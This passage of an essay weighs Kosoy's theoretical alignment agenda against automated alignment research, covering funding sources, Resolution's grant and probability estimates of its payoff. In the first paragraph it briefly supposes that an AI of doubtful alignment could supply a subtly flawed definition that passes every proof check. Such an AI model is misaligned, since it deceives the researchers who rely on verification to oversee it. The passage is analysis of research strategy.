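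The same limit appears elsewhere in work on automated research. In its post, Redwood Research expects the largest near-term gains on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Anthropic studied whether AI agents can retrain models to reduce common failures such as deception and sycophancy. It chose these failures partly because success can be measured with public benchmarks, unlike in alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith examines the ways such automation could fail. A definition of "agent" or "user" would be risky to accept on trust from an AI whose alignment is in doubt, because a small flaw in the definition could pass every proof check.

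Sequent, the organisation now called Resolution, is betting that theory will nevertheless be easier to automate well. In an announcement, its founders said they believe a more principled approach gives better filters for deciding which directions to pursue. They are partly right, because a proof checker rejects a false theorem however persuasive the argument for it, while an experiment with a subtle flaw can mislead everyone. But a proof checker doesn't reject a theorem that is true and irrelevant. The founders also said in the announcement that alignment may not be ready in time for superintelligence. As Resolution, they expect to settle for much less than their ideal of a safety proof before anyone builds superintelligence.

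Readers of Kosoy's 2023 article have drawn opposite conclusions about her agenda from the prospect of automated alignment research. One wrote that people like to talk about automating this research but seldom think about what the automated researchers should do, and suggested that they might work on Kosoy's problems. Another thought that agendas built around automation were a better bet than hers.

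Nobody seems to have reported an AI system settling one of the agenda's open problems, though trying it would take little effort. Two candidates are Kosoy's conjecture about axioms for the maximin rule and the question of whether her two versions of the agency measure always agree up to a constant. If an AI settled a dozen such questions in a week and the theory was still no closer to practical use, that would show that proofs had never been the main obstacle.

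### What the bet costs

The agenda is cheap to fund. In her appeal for a third researcher, Kosoy listed the sources of the $400,000 spent in the previous year: the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund went to her personally, not to CORAL. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single grant 400 times as large as CORAL's yearly spending.

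Researchers are scarcer than money, but the agenda uses few of those either. One commenter on *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work of some kind, so two or three on this theory come to about one in a hundred. Soares wrote that he would start to like humanity's odds if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas, even if he doubted each one. If each had a 1% chance, like the product above, and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

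$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Slow theoretical agendas wouldn't be independent bets, because they would all face the same deadline. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI comes late enough for slow theoretical work to finish, and that each agenda then has a 5% chance of succeeding. Each has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 20%, however many there are. This supports keeping some people on slow theory, but not putting most of them there.

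At its present size, the agenda is easy to defend, even to someone who gives it only a 1% chance and is unimpressed by its experimental record. Expanding it to twenty or fifty people would take researchers away from work that might pay off sooner. The missing tests matter more for that decision, because a funder has so little else to go on. Suppose a funder who gives the agenda a 17% chance of being useful pays for a test that a useful theory would pass 60% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. A pass would raise the estimate to about 55%, and a failure would lower it to about 8%. At CORAL's recent spending, one more person for a year costs around $200,000, which is little to spend on a test that would help the funder decide whether to hire the other eighteen.
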